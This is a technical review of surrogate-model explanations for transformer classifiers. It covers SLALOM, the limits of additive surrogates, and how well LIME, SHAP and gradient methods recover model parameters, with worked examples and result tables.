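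The bound limits how many arbitrary, unrelated outputs a network can memorise, but sums are not arbitrary. A linear model with ten weights gives the right output for every sequence of ten different words without storing any of them. In the construction above, the feed-forward network receives only $p$ and $m$, so it never has to identify the sequence. The difficulty of its task depends on the range of lengths and the accuracy required, not on the number of possible sequences.

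Long texts make the task harder. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, study a construction in which a token attends only to its own copies, so that each copy of a token that appears $x$ times gets a weight of $1/x$. A feed-forward network then has to turn $1/x$ back into $x$. They prove that a network precise enough to tell all counts up to $n$ apart must have a width proportional to $n$. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes a related problem with positions. The values $1/t$ get closer together as $t$ grows, so telling neighbouring positions apart requires rapidly growing parameters. For example, the reciprocals of 31 and 32 differ by about 0.001, and those of 1,001 and 1,002 by about a millionth.

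An additive surrogate doesn't need an exact token count, though. Mistaking 1,001 tokens for 1,002 changes the recovered sum by 0.1%. If a fixed percentage error is acceptable, the linear pieces that approximate $1/x$ can get longer as $x$ grows, so the number of pieces needed grows only logarithmically with input length.

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers with trainable position encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Without position encodings, they can still approximate any such function that treats token order as irrelevant. The first class includes additive models, and the second includes linear models. Neither theorem contradicts Leemann and colleagues' impossibility result, because Yun and colleagues fix the sequence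 length, and at a fixed length a sum is just the average times a constant. The impossibility comes entirely from varying the length, and it disappears if shorter texts are padded to length $C$ with tokens that the model can attend to.

Universal approximation is weak evidence about practical models. In Yun and colleagues' construction, the number of attention layers grows exponentially with the embedding dimension. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) also reports that, in the worst case, transformers must be excessively large to approximate smooth functions. The two-number construction is more informative here because it needs only one attention head and one feed-forward network.

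### What trained transformers compute

A practical transformer can represent a linear model approximately, so the remaining question is whether training produces one. Leemann and colleagues ran their experiments on unmodified models, with position embeddings and, for BERT, the classification token at the start. In one example, they take a four-layer BERT's log odds on texts of one or two words, choose an additive model's weights to match the first four texts, and use those weights to predict the log odds for the fifth.

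| Text | BERT's log odds | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 |

Matching BERT's outputs for "perfect" and "worst" sets their first-position weights to 2.5 and −2.6. Adding a second "perfect" doesn't change the output, so the second-position weight of "perfect" is 0, and that of "worst" is 0.1. The prediction for "worst perfect" is therefore −2.6 + 0 = −2.6. (The paper prints 2.6, which is the prediction for "perfect worst".) BERT outputs 0.0, which is close to the average of its outputs for the two words, −0.05.

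The example proves that this BERT isn't additive, but an additive model can fit it better than the error of 2.6 suggests. A least-squares fit to all five texts would be off by 0.65 on four of them and exact on "worst worst". That is still a poor fit for a model with four free parameters and five outputs to match.

In the larger experiment, which tests learning directly, Leemann and colleagues built a dataset from ten words with known weights. Four neutral words, such as "movie", have a weight of 0, and the other six range from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect". Each text has up to 30 words, 15 on average, drawn independently at random. The log odds for a text equal the sum of its words' weights, and its label is drawn at random with the resulting probability. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts for five epochs of 5,000 texts each, along with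 fully connected ReLU networks.

Leemann and colleagues then gave the models texts consisting only of the word "perfect", repeated more and more times. The correct log odds rise by 1.5 with every copy. The fully connected networks' outputs matched this increase fairly well, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference. Shapley values computed for the transformers on these texts also did not match the true weight of 1.5.

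These test texts are very unlike the training texts. "Perfect" makes up one word in twenty of the training data, and only about one training text in 1,200 contains it five times or more. The log odds of training texts have a standard deviation of about 2.4, whereas twenty copies of "perfect" have log odds of 30. A model can't learn much about such values from labels either, since log odds of 5 already mean a probability above 0.99. A ReLU network that receives word counts has an advantage on this test because the counts already give the text's length, and the network's output eventually changes linearly as one count increases.

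A transformer can also fit the training data well without learning sums. Most texts have between 12 and 18 words, so the average weight multiplied by 15 is usually close to the sum. A model that ignored length and always used this approximation would have a mean squared error of about 0.2 on the true log odds, whose variance is 5.6, so it would account for about 96% of the variance. It would also always get the sign right, because a sum and an average have the same sign.

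On texts like those in the training data, transformers were much closer to linear than their flat response to repeated "perfect" suggests. Leemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new texts from the training distribution and fitted surrogates to the trained transformers' log odds. The linear surrogate's mean squared error ranged from 0.20 for a one-layer GPT-2 to 0.51 for a twelve-layer DistilBERT, which is small compared with the variance of 5.6 in the true log odds. SLALOM, their attention-shaped surrogate, had a lower error on every model.

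The experiment shows that training didn't produce a model that adds up weights at every length, even though the architectures could closely approximate one. It leaves open what the same models would learn from texts ranging from a few words to several hundred, where averaging would cause much larger errors.

### Evidence from counting

Counting is a sum in which every matching token has a weight of 1. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in a sequence. They proved that weights that solve this task exist for a softmax model with a start token and a single hidden neuron if the embedding dimension is at least the size of the alphabet.

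Training also produced accurate models. With an alphabet of 32 tokens and a start token, models reached close to 100% accuracy when the embedding dimension exceeded 32. One model with only two hidden neurons reached 99.9%, and its attention weight on the start token varied with the count. Without a start token, softmax models came close to 100% only when they also had more hidden neurons than there were tokens in the alphabet. Every sequence in the main experiments had ten tokens, so these models never handled varying lengths.

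Other trained models also rely on a constant reference token. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, adding a start token fixed severe counting failures in models with rotary or no positional encodings, though it helped less on inputs outside the training range. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a model without a start token that used a delimiter in the text instead and miscounted when the number of delimited regions changed.

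Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and the error rose sharply as soon as the test sequences exceeded that length. They also asked four language models with two to four billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, to count without intermediate reasoning. All four got worse as sequences grew, although Qwen and Phi, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic data, did much better than the other two. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

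Only part of the difficulty in these experiments carries over to additive models. Yehudai and colleagues found that counting gets harder when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding dimension, because the model has to keep every token's count separate. A linear model needs only one running total, so each token's value vector can store its weight in a single coordinate, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The difficulty with length does carry over, because both tasks require the model to turn an average back into a total.

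Training seems to find interactions between tokens more readily than additive functions. *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (Zucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one-layer models in which pairs of tokens interact through a weight matrix and a nonlinear function. With $M$ training examples, the best achievable error shrinks as $M^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the nonlinear function. This is the usual rate for estimating a function of one variable, and it doesn't depend on the number of tokens or, within limits, on the embedding dimension. Attention-style models can therefore learn pairwise interactions, which no additive surrogate can express, from relatively little data. The result includes no comparison with learning additive functions, so it can't show that they are harder for these models to learn.

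### Changing the architecture

Another option is to change the transformer so that additive effects are easier to represent or find. The normalisation in the proof is a design choice. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of SoftMax Attention*, found empirically that a simple vector norm can replace the softmax denominator. When the embedding dimension was large enough, Behrens and colleagues' softmax-free models counted about equally well with and without a start token. But Luo and colleagues warn that simply removing the denominator makes training unstable in practice.

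Luo and colleagues instead keep the softmax and multiply each attention weight by a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The weights no longer have to sum to one, so a text of identical tokens no longer has to produce identical outputs. They proved that the modified transformer is a universal approximator for sequences of a fixed length, and it solved two synthetic position tasks on which the standard versions failed. They aimed to represent more functions, including additive ones, but their design does not encourage the trained model to be additive.

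Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, address that problem for tabular data. They adapt a tabular transformer so that people can identify each feature's marginal effect, meaning its own contribution to the prediction, even when features interact in complex ways. They justify this theoretically and report that the model can match the predictive performance of black-box models. The design separates the additive part of the model from the rest, so the whole model doesn't have to be additive. An additive surrogate fitted afterwards has to absorb interactions into its weights or leave them as error.

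Tables also avoid the central difficulty in Leemann and colleagues' proof, varying input length, because every row has the same number of features. A version for text would have to handle varying length, for example with a start token or a changed denominator. It would also require training a new model, so it can't help explain an existing classifier.

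## SLALOM, a surrogate shaped like attention

Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on sums, but the transformers barely responded to extra copies of a word, which is how an average behaves. The surrogate that Leemann and colleagues propose, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), therefore averages rather than adds.

### Value scores and importance scores

SLALOM gives every token two scores. The value score $v$ is the log odds for a text consisting of that token alone. The importance score $s$ determines how much the token counts when other tokens are present. The surrogate's log odds for a text $t$ are a weighted average of its tokens' value scores:

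$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i(t) = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

The weights come from a softmax, as in an attention head, so they are positive and sum to one. They depend only on differences between importance scores. A token whose importance is 1 higher than another's gets 2.72 times its weight, and adding the same number to every importance score leaves the weights unchanged. To make the scores unique, Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importance scores over the vocabulary at a constant such as 0, which leaves SLALOM with $2V-1$ free parameters for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. It needs no separate offset, since adding a number to every value score adds it to every output.

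The following scores for the film review match the invented classifier's outputs on each word alone and on the two pairs that include "overlong".

| Word | Value $v$ | Importance $s$ | $\exp(s)$ | Weight $\alpha$ | $\alpha v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 2.0 | 0.196 | 1.216 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| warm | 1.6 | 0.014 | 1.014 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| overlong | −2.0 | −0.210 | 0.811 | 0.267 | −0.533 |

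The last column sums to 0.8, which is SLALOM's output for the full review. The classifier's output was 1.2.

The output for a text containing only "funny" is 2.0, however many times the word is repeated. Repetition does change the output in a mixed text. "Funny, overlong" has log odds of 0.4, and a second "funny" raises them to 1.0 because the two copies now receive 75% of the weight. A word with a positive value can also lower the output. Adding "warm" to "funny" lowers the output from 2.0 to 1.8, whereas adding a word with a positive weight in a linear model always raises the output.

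A reader therefore has to read the two scores together. In one film review that Leemann and colleagues explain, "the" has a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word can override it. "Bad" and "fun" both have high importance, with values of opposite sign. Predicting the output for a whole text by hand is harder with SLALOM than with a linear surrogate, because it takes exponentials and a division. Leemann and colleagues leave testing SLALOM with users to future work.

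For more than two classes, each token keeps a single importance score and gets one value score $v_c$ for each class $c$. A token's value scores must sum to zero. The surrogate computes $F_c(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\, v_c(t_i)$ for each class, and a softmax over the $F_c$ gives the class probabilities. $F_c$ is then the log probability of class $c$ minus the average log probability of all the classes. With $K$ classes there are $(K-1)V$ free value scores and $V-1$ free importance scores, or $KV-1$ in total. The paper's count of $(K-1)V-1$ can't be right because it gives $V-1$ for two classes instead of $2V-1$.

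### How one attention head computes a SLALOM

Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without position embeddings can compute any SLALOM exactly if its embeddings and attention heads have at least three dimensions. Their construction works as follows, with a few slips in the printed version corrected.

1. The embedding of a token $\tau$ holds its two scores: $(s(\tau), v(\tau), 0, \dots)$.
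2. The query is constant. A zero weight matrix and a bias make it $(\sqrt{d}, 0, 0, \dots)$ at every position, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. The key carries the importance score: $(s(t_j), 0, 0, \dots)$. The attention score $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ therefore equals $s(t_j)$, and the softmax turns these scores into SLALOM's weights.
4. The value vector holds the value score in its third coordinate: $(0, 0, v(t_j), \dots)$. The head's output is then $(0, 0, F(t), \dots)$.
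5. The model adds this output to the embedding at the position the classifier uses. That embedding has a zero in its third coordinate, so $F(t)$ arrives there intact. The feed-forward block passes it on, and the classifier returns the logits 0 and $F(t)$.

The printed version reverses the roles of query and key, making the key constant while the query contains the importance score. Every token would then get the same attention score, the importance of the token at the query's position. The head would return a plain average, which is 0.53 for the film review instead of 0.8. The printed value matrix also leaves the value score in the second coordinate, where the model would add the value of the token at the classifier's position to the average. The printed query also doesn't cancel the division by $\sqrt{d}$. None of these errors affects the theorem.

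Extra heads can contribute zero, and extra layers can pass their input through unchanged. A start token such as BERT's classification token needs an importance score low enough to make its weight negligible.

The one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse applies a linear function to the output of each head and averages the results, with no feed-forward network. If it has one head and no position embeddings or padding, it is a SLALOM whose importance scores are the attention scores and whose value scores come from applying the linear function to each value vector. With several heads it is an average of several SLALOMs, which generally can't be described by two scores per token.

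### The effect of removing a token

People often want a single number for each token, such as the change in output when the token disappears. To derive one, Leemann and colleagues multiply each token's term by a factor $\lambda_i$, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$F(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \exp(s(t_i))\, v(t_i)}{\sum_i \lambda_i \exp(s(t_i))}$$

Call the denominator $Z$. Differentiating the fraction with respect to $\lambda_i$ and setting every factor to 1 gives

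$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))\, v(t_i)}{Z} - \frac{\exp(s(t_i))\, F}{Z} = \alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F)$$

This is the rate at which the output falls as a token is softly removed, that is, as its factor drops below 1. A token supports the current output to the extent that its value exceeds it. Deleting the token completely also redistributes its weight among the others, so the output falls by $\alpha_i(v(t_i)-F)/(1-\alpha_i)$.

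Leemann and colleagues derive $\alpha_i(v(t_i)-F)$ and shorten it to $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, on the grounds that $F$ and $Z$ are the same for every token. Dropping $Z$ is harmless because it only rescales the scores, but dropping $F$ changes their relative sizes, since the formula subtracts $F$ from each value before multiplying by the weight. The table below shows the shortcut divided by $Z$, which puts it on the same scale as the other columns.

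| Word | Soft removal | Full deletion | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.480 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| warm | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.533 |
| overlong | −0.747 | −1.018 | −0.533 |

The output for the full review is 0.8. Soft removal and full deletion both rank "overlong" as the word with the largest effect, while the shortcut ranks "funny" first and ties "overlong" with "warm". For the text "warm, overlong", the output is exactly 0, and soft removal and the shortcut both give 0.889 for "warm" and −0.889 for "overlong". For "funny, warm", the output is 1.82, and the two methods give "warm" scores with opposite signs. Soft removal gives −0.10, because the output rises without the word, while the shortcut gives 0.73.

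On the scale used in the table, the shortcut divides the output among the tokens, so its scores sum to $F$, whereas the soft-removal effects always sum to zero. It also gives the effect of replacing a word with a neutral placeholder that has a value of 0 and the same importance, instead of deleting the word. The total weight stays the same, so the output falls by exactly $\alpha_i v(t_i)$.

Lopardo and colleagues found a similar expression for LIME when it replaces words with an "unknown" token. In their one-layer classifier, on long texts of distinct words, a word's LIME coefficient is approximately 1.5 times its attention-weighted value minus the same quantity for the "unknown" token. The approximation closely matched LIME's coefficients on a 99-token review, even though the review repeated some words. Their formula for the classifier's gradient, by contrast, includes the difference between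 a token's value vector and the current weighted average, as soft removal does. The choice between the shortcut and soft removal therefore depends partly on whether the explanation is about replacing words or deleting them.

### What SLALOM cannot express

SLALOM's output is a weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of the values it averages. The film classifier gives log odds of 2.0 for "funny", 1.6 for "warm" and 2.8 for the two together, which is outside that range, so no SLALOM can match all three outputs. The linear surrogate's prediction of 3.1 for the pair was much closer than the 1.8 that SLALOM gives with the scores above. SLALOM can't describe any model that gives more extreme log odds for two words together than for either word alone.

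For the same reason, "not bad" can't be positive if "not" and "bad" both have negative values. Giving "not" a positive value doesn't solve the problem, because if "good" also has a positive value, "not good" averages to a positive value. A linear surrogate can't get both phrases right either, because "good" would need a lower weight than "bad".

Real models do distinguish these phrases. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) examines a BERT sentiment classifier that labels "not good" negative and "not bad" positive. In "not bad", the two words interact in an internal layer, and "bad" then has a large positive influence. The paper suggests, as speculation from a few examples, that the model treats "not" as negative by default and as a negation only before a negative adjective.

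Even one layer can get around SLALOM's range limit if it has two heads. Suppose the classifier averages two heads with these values:

| | Value of "not" | Value of "bad" | Higher importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | −6 | "not", by 3 |
| Head 2 | −6 | 4 | "bad", by 3 |

Each word alone gives an average of −1. When the words appear together, each head puts 95% of its weight on the word it assigns a value of 4, so the output is about 3.5. The range limit therefore comes from SLALOM's single pair of scores and doesn't apply to transformers in general.

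Training may not make use of such possibilities. In *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and Lu (2023) studied a simple self-attention classifier in the limit of infinite width. Its output is a weighted sum of one score per token, and they conclude that such models may not capture meaningful phrases beyond individual tokens. SLALOM's limitation probably matters less for such a model than for a deep BERT.

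SLALOM also gives the same output for every ordering of the same tokens. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words, so SLALOM assigns them the same log odds. A linear surrogate has the same limitation, but an additive model with position-dependent weights can give the two phrases different outputs.

Text length has no effect of its own, since only the proportions of the tokens matter. Transformers often behave more like this than like a sum. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports that a DistilBERT classifier's confidence that a text is negative rises only from 0.9981 for "a bad movie" to 0.9984 for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", or from about 6.3 to 6.4 in log odds. A weighted average of four similar words would produce this pattern, but so would a model whose outputs level off near certainty, so the example can't establish that DistilBERT averages.

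Adding a start token to SLALOM's vocabulary removes the length limit. If the start token has a value of 0 and far outweighs every other token, SLALOM can compute the same near-sum as a transformer that concentrates attention on its start token. But a token's value score then no longer equals the output for that token on its own. If the start token has 3,000 times the weight of any other, a word that adds 1.7 to the log odds needs a value score of about 5,100.

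### Fit to transformers trained on linear data

Leemann and colleagues fitted three surrogates to the transformers from the ten-word experiment. The table gives their mean squared errors.

| Model | Layers | Linear | Additive | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| BERT | 6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
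| DistilBERT | 2 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

SLALOM's error is 45% to 72% lower than the linear surrogate's for BERT and DistilBERT, but only 11% to 34% lower for GPT-2. For GPT-2 with one or two layers, the reduction is about as large as the reported uncertainty. The reduction may be smaller for GPT-2 because its classifier has direct access to the text's length, so the model may come closer to a true sum. SLALOM has 19 free parameters here and the linear surrogate has 11 (10 weights and an offset), but with 10,000 texts the extra parameters create little risk of overfitting.

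SLALOM is less accurate for deeper BERT models, with the error rising from 0.07 for one layer to 0.24 for six. This is unsurprising because SLALOM is modelled on a single head in a single layer.

The additive model's results are misleading. It has the largest error in every row, and Leemann and colleagues stress that it fails to match the transformers despite having 15 times as many parameters as SLALOM. But every linear model is also an additive model, one that gives each word the same weight at every position. A plain least-squares fit of the additive model therefore could not have had a larger error than the linear model on the fitting texts, and 10,000 texts are enough to keep overfitting small with 300 weights.

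The difference must come from the fitting method. Leemann and colleagues used ordinary least squares for the linear model. For the additive model they used the lasso with a penalty of 0.01, because the unpenalised fit was numerically unstable. The lasso pulls every weight towards zero, most strongly for features that are rarely present. Each of the 300 features indicates one word at one position. If the software adds the penalty to half the mean squared error, as is common, a feature present in 5% of texts loses about 0.2 from its weight. Summed over all positions, this shrinkage is enough to explain the gap. The results therefore support SLALOM over linear surrogates for these models, but they don't show how well additive surrogates can do.

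### What the two scores track

Real reviews have no known word weights to compare with, so Leemann and colleagues used a Naive Bayes classifier as a stand-in. Naive Bayes treats the words of a text as independent once the class is known, which makes its log odds a sum of one weight per word. They computed each weight from how often the word occurs in positive and negative reviews. They trained two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on 5,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset and explained their predictions on 50 test reviews.

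Value scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the Naive Bayes weights. Importance scores don't distinguish positive words from negative ones, so Leemann and colleagues compared them with the absolute size of the weights and found an average rank correlation of 0.34. Words strongly associated with either class therefore tend to have somewhat higher importance scores.

Sun and colleagues' analysis suggests why value scores should resemble Naive Bayes weights. In their self-attention model, training raises a token's score when the token appears in positive texts and lowers it when the token appears in negative ones. Naive Bayes counts the same co-occurrences directly. The correlation is thus good evidence that value scores capture the sentiment of individual words, but it provides little evidence about whether SLALOM combines those words correctly.

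Other methods did about as well on some models. LIME's correlations were 0.69 on DistilBERT and 0.62 on BERT but only 0.21 on GPT-2, while SHAP's ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output backwards through the network instead of fitting a surrogate, averaged 0.65. SLALOM's value scores averaged 0.64 when Leemann and colleagues fitted it to two-token texts, but 0.51 when they fitted it to full reviews with a few tokens deleted.

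For a second comparison, they used the restaurant reviews with human-marked words from Yelp-HAT, a dataset that Sen et al. (2020) collected in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* to compare the words people and neural networks focus on. Leemann and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each explanation score separates marked tokens from unmarked ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They ignored the signs of all signed scores, including value scores.

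| Six-layer model | Value | Importance | Shortcut | LIME | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| DistilBERT | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.703 |
| GPT-2 | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.671 | 0.699 |

Importance scores are at most slightly better than value scores at picking out the marked words, and on DistilBERT they are slightly worse (standard errors are about 0.01). An earlier version of the paper reported a much clearer advantage on BERT, 0.72 against 0.57, and described importance scores as the strongest predictor of human attention. The later figures don't support such a sharp distinction between the roles of the two scores.

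Leemann and colleagues repeated this comparison with BLOOM-7.1B, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, and Mamba-2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer. The results were in a similar range to the smaller models' results, except that importance scores did worse on Mamba. The researchers suggest that value scores and the shortcut may be more reliable for large models without attention. They also fitted SLALOM to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, using the probabilities each model gave to the answers "0" and "1" when asked to classify a film review. They present the highlighted reviews as a demonstration and offer no guarantees, since they don't know how those models are built.

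The two scores can also help find weaknesses in a classifier. In a case study on BERT, Leemann and colleagues computed scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews and kept those with an importance above 2. Some tokens with strongly negative values were words that aren't obviously negative, such as "somehow", "anyway", "maybe" and "surprised". They made four small changes to a positive review, including adding some of these words, and BERT classified it as negative although its content was essentially the same. They report no comparison with adding other words, so it isn't clear how much the scores helped in finding the changes.

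## Recovering true parameters when the model belongs to the surrogate class

Nobody knows the true scores of the words in a real film review, so Leemann and colleagues had to compare SLALOM's scores with Naive Bayes weights and human annotations. The recovery requirement concerns models that do have true parameters because they belong to the surrogate class. Few models that need explaining are that simple, but for those that are, the correct parameters are known, and several popular methods don't recover them.

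### The recovery condition

Han and colleagues state the condition within local function approximation. Suppose the explained model $f$ belongs to the surrogate class $G$. A method performs model recovery if, for its type of alteration, some distribution of alterations makes the best-fitting surrogate $g^*$ equal to $f$ on all inputs, including those far from the explained input $x_0$.

Since $f$ is a candidate and has zero loss, the best candidate $g^*$ must also have zero loss. A valid loss is zero only when $f$ and $g^*$ agree on every altered input. If the altered inputs cover the whole domain, the two functions are equal everywhere.

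Recovery can fail when the alterations leave out inputs on which two members of the class differ. For example, if a neighbourhood always deletes "funny" and "warm" together, LIME can't separate their weights. LIME still meets the condition on this example because another distribution of deletions would separate them. A method that can recover a model may still fail to do so with the settings someone uses.

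Han and colleagues' condition is about functions, whereas Leemann and colleagues' requirement is about parameters. Different parameters can give the same function. For example, adding the same number to all of SLALOM's importance scores leaves its function unchanged. Zucker and colleagues prove that their learning rates for attention-style models hold even when the data can't separate the weight matrix from the nonlinear function. Parameter recovery only makes sense if a convention fixes one set of parameters for each function, as SLALOM does by fixing the sum of its importance scores.

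### Eight methods on one linear model

The example model $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ outputs 6.5 for the input $x_0 = (4, 0.5)$. The table shows how Han and colleagues describe eight methods as linear surrogates and what each method returns for this model.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_0$ plus normal noise of vanishing width | gradient matching | 2, −3 |
| SmoothGrad | $x_0$ plus normal noise | gradient matching | 2, −3 |
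| C-LIME | $x_0$ plus normal noise | squared error | 2, −3 |
| Gradient × input | $x_0$ times a number just below 1 | gradient matching | 8, −1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_0$ times a number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching | 8, −1.5 |
| LIME | features on or off, versions near $x_0$ count more | squared error | 8, −1.5 |
| KernelSHAP | features on or off, Shapley weighting | squared error | 8, −1.5 |
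| Occlusion | one feature off at a time | squared error on the drop in output | 8, −1.5 |

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each feature. Gradient matching penalises the squared difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$ with respect to the alteration. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so this method can't determine an offset, and Han and colleagues set it to $f(0)$ separately.

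The first three methods add noise to the input and return the weights of $f$. The gradient of $f$ is (2, −3) everywhere, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, also gives (2, −3). C-LIME regresses the output on the noise $\xi$. Since $f(x_0 + \xi) = 6.5 + 2\xi_1 - 3\xi_2$, the slopes are again 2 and −3.

The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If "off" means zero, the model outputs 0 with both features off, 8 with only the first on, −1.5 with only the second on and 6.5 with both on. A regression on ones and zeros fits these four outputs perfectly with coefficients of 8 and −1.5. Because the fit is perfect, the weight given to each output doesn't change the coefficients, so LIME and KernelSHAP agree (apart from the small effect of LIME's penalty on large coefficients). Occlusion subtracts the output without a feature from the full output, which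 gives $6.5 - (-1.5) = 8$ for the first feature and $6.5 - 8 = -1.5$ for the second. Gradient × input multiplies (2, −3) by (4, 0.5). Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient on the line from zero to $x_0$ by the same values.

The two answers rank the features differently, because the second feature has the larger weight but the first contributes more to this output. Han and colleagues count weight times input as a failure of recovery and attribute it to a mismatch in the loss, which evaluates $f$ on the altered input but $g$ only on the ones and zeros. If the regression used the actual feature values, 0 and 4 for the first feature, its slope would be 2. Someone who knows $x_0$ can also recover this weight by dividing 8 by 4. Division fails only for a feature whose value is 0, because its contribution is 0 whatever its weight.

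Weight times input is the right explanation of how one prediction came about, because the contributions, 8 and −1.5, add up to the output of 6.5. The weights, 2 and −3, do not add up to the output, but they show how it would change if a feature increased.

When every input is 0 or 1, as when a word is absent or present, a present word's weight equals its contribution. Han and colleagues therefore recommend on/off methods for binary data. The weight and the contribution differ again when a word is repeated. LIME deletes all copies of a word at once, so if a linear model gives "funny" a weight of 1.7 and the text contains it twice, LIME's coefficient is 3.4.

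### Tests on real data and a counterexample

Han and colleagues checked these results on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records of countries' health, economic and demographic data, with life expectancy as the outcome. The other, HELOC, has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, and the outcome is whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. They trained a linear regression on the first and a logistic regression on the second, then explained 100 random test points from each using surrogates of the same form as the model. They tested every method in the table except C-LIME. Gradients and SmoothGrad returned the models' weights, and the other five returned weights times inputs.

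Linear models are an easy case for on/off methods because two points determine a straight line. Han and colleagues give a counterexample with another class, sums of sine waves $\sum_i \sin(w_i x_i)$. With $x_0 = 1$ and a single feature, an on/off method uses only the outputs at 0 and 1. Both outputs are 0 whenever $w$ is a multiple of $\pi$, such as 0, $\pi$ or $2\pi$. No choice of weighting can separate these models, since the method never evaluates the model between 0 and 1. The same problem occurs with other values of $w$, such as 1 and 2.14, which both give an output of 0.84 at 1.

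They conclude that none of the eight methods suits features with many discrete values, and recommend designing new alterations for such data. Text is such data if each position can hold any of thousands of tokens. Deleting "funny" shows how the model responds to the presence of "funny", but not how it would respond to "dull" in the same place.

### Shapley values and additive models

Additive models allow curves as well as straight lines, so a feature may have no single weight to recover. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values recover the contribution of each feature's curve, apart from a constant.

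To calculate Shapley values on tabular data, we need to decide what the output is when some features are absent. The "interventional" version keeps the present features at their values, draws the absent ones from the dataset regardless of the present ones, and averages the outputs. For an additive model $f(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, this gives

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

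where $S$ is the set of present features and $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ is the average of $f_i$ over the data. When feature $i$ enters, it replaces $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ with $f_i(x_i)$ and changes nothing else. The change is the same in every order of entry, so the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

For example, let $f(x) = x_1^2 + 2x_2$, with averages of 5 for $x_1^2$ and 1 for $x_2$. At $x = (3, 2)$, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $9 - 5 = 4$ and $4 - 2 = 2$. Each is a single point on a curve. To see the whole curve $x_1^2 - 5$, we have to compute Shapley values for many inputs and plot them against $x_1$.

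Subtracting the mean removes only information that no method could recover, because the constants in the individual curves are arbitrary. For example, $x_1^2 + 2x_2$ is the same function as $(x_1^2 - 5) + (2x_2 + 5)$. If $f$ is linear, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which differs from both the weight and the weight times the input. KernelSHAP's results in the table above equal the weight times the input because features that were "off" were set to zero. With dataset averages instead of zeros, the results would be measured from the mean.

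Bordt and von Luxburg checked how closely the default KernelSHAP software follows the theorem. They trained an additive model on census data about commuting and computed KernelSHAP values for test points. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. They also proved that Shapley-based explanations with interaction terms recover additive models with interactions, provided the explanation includes interactions among at least as many features as the model does.

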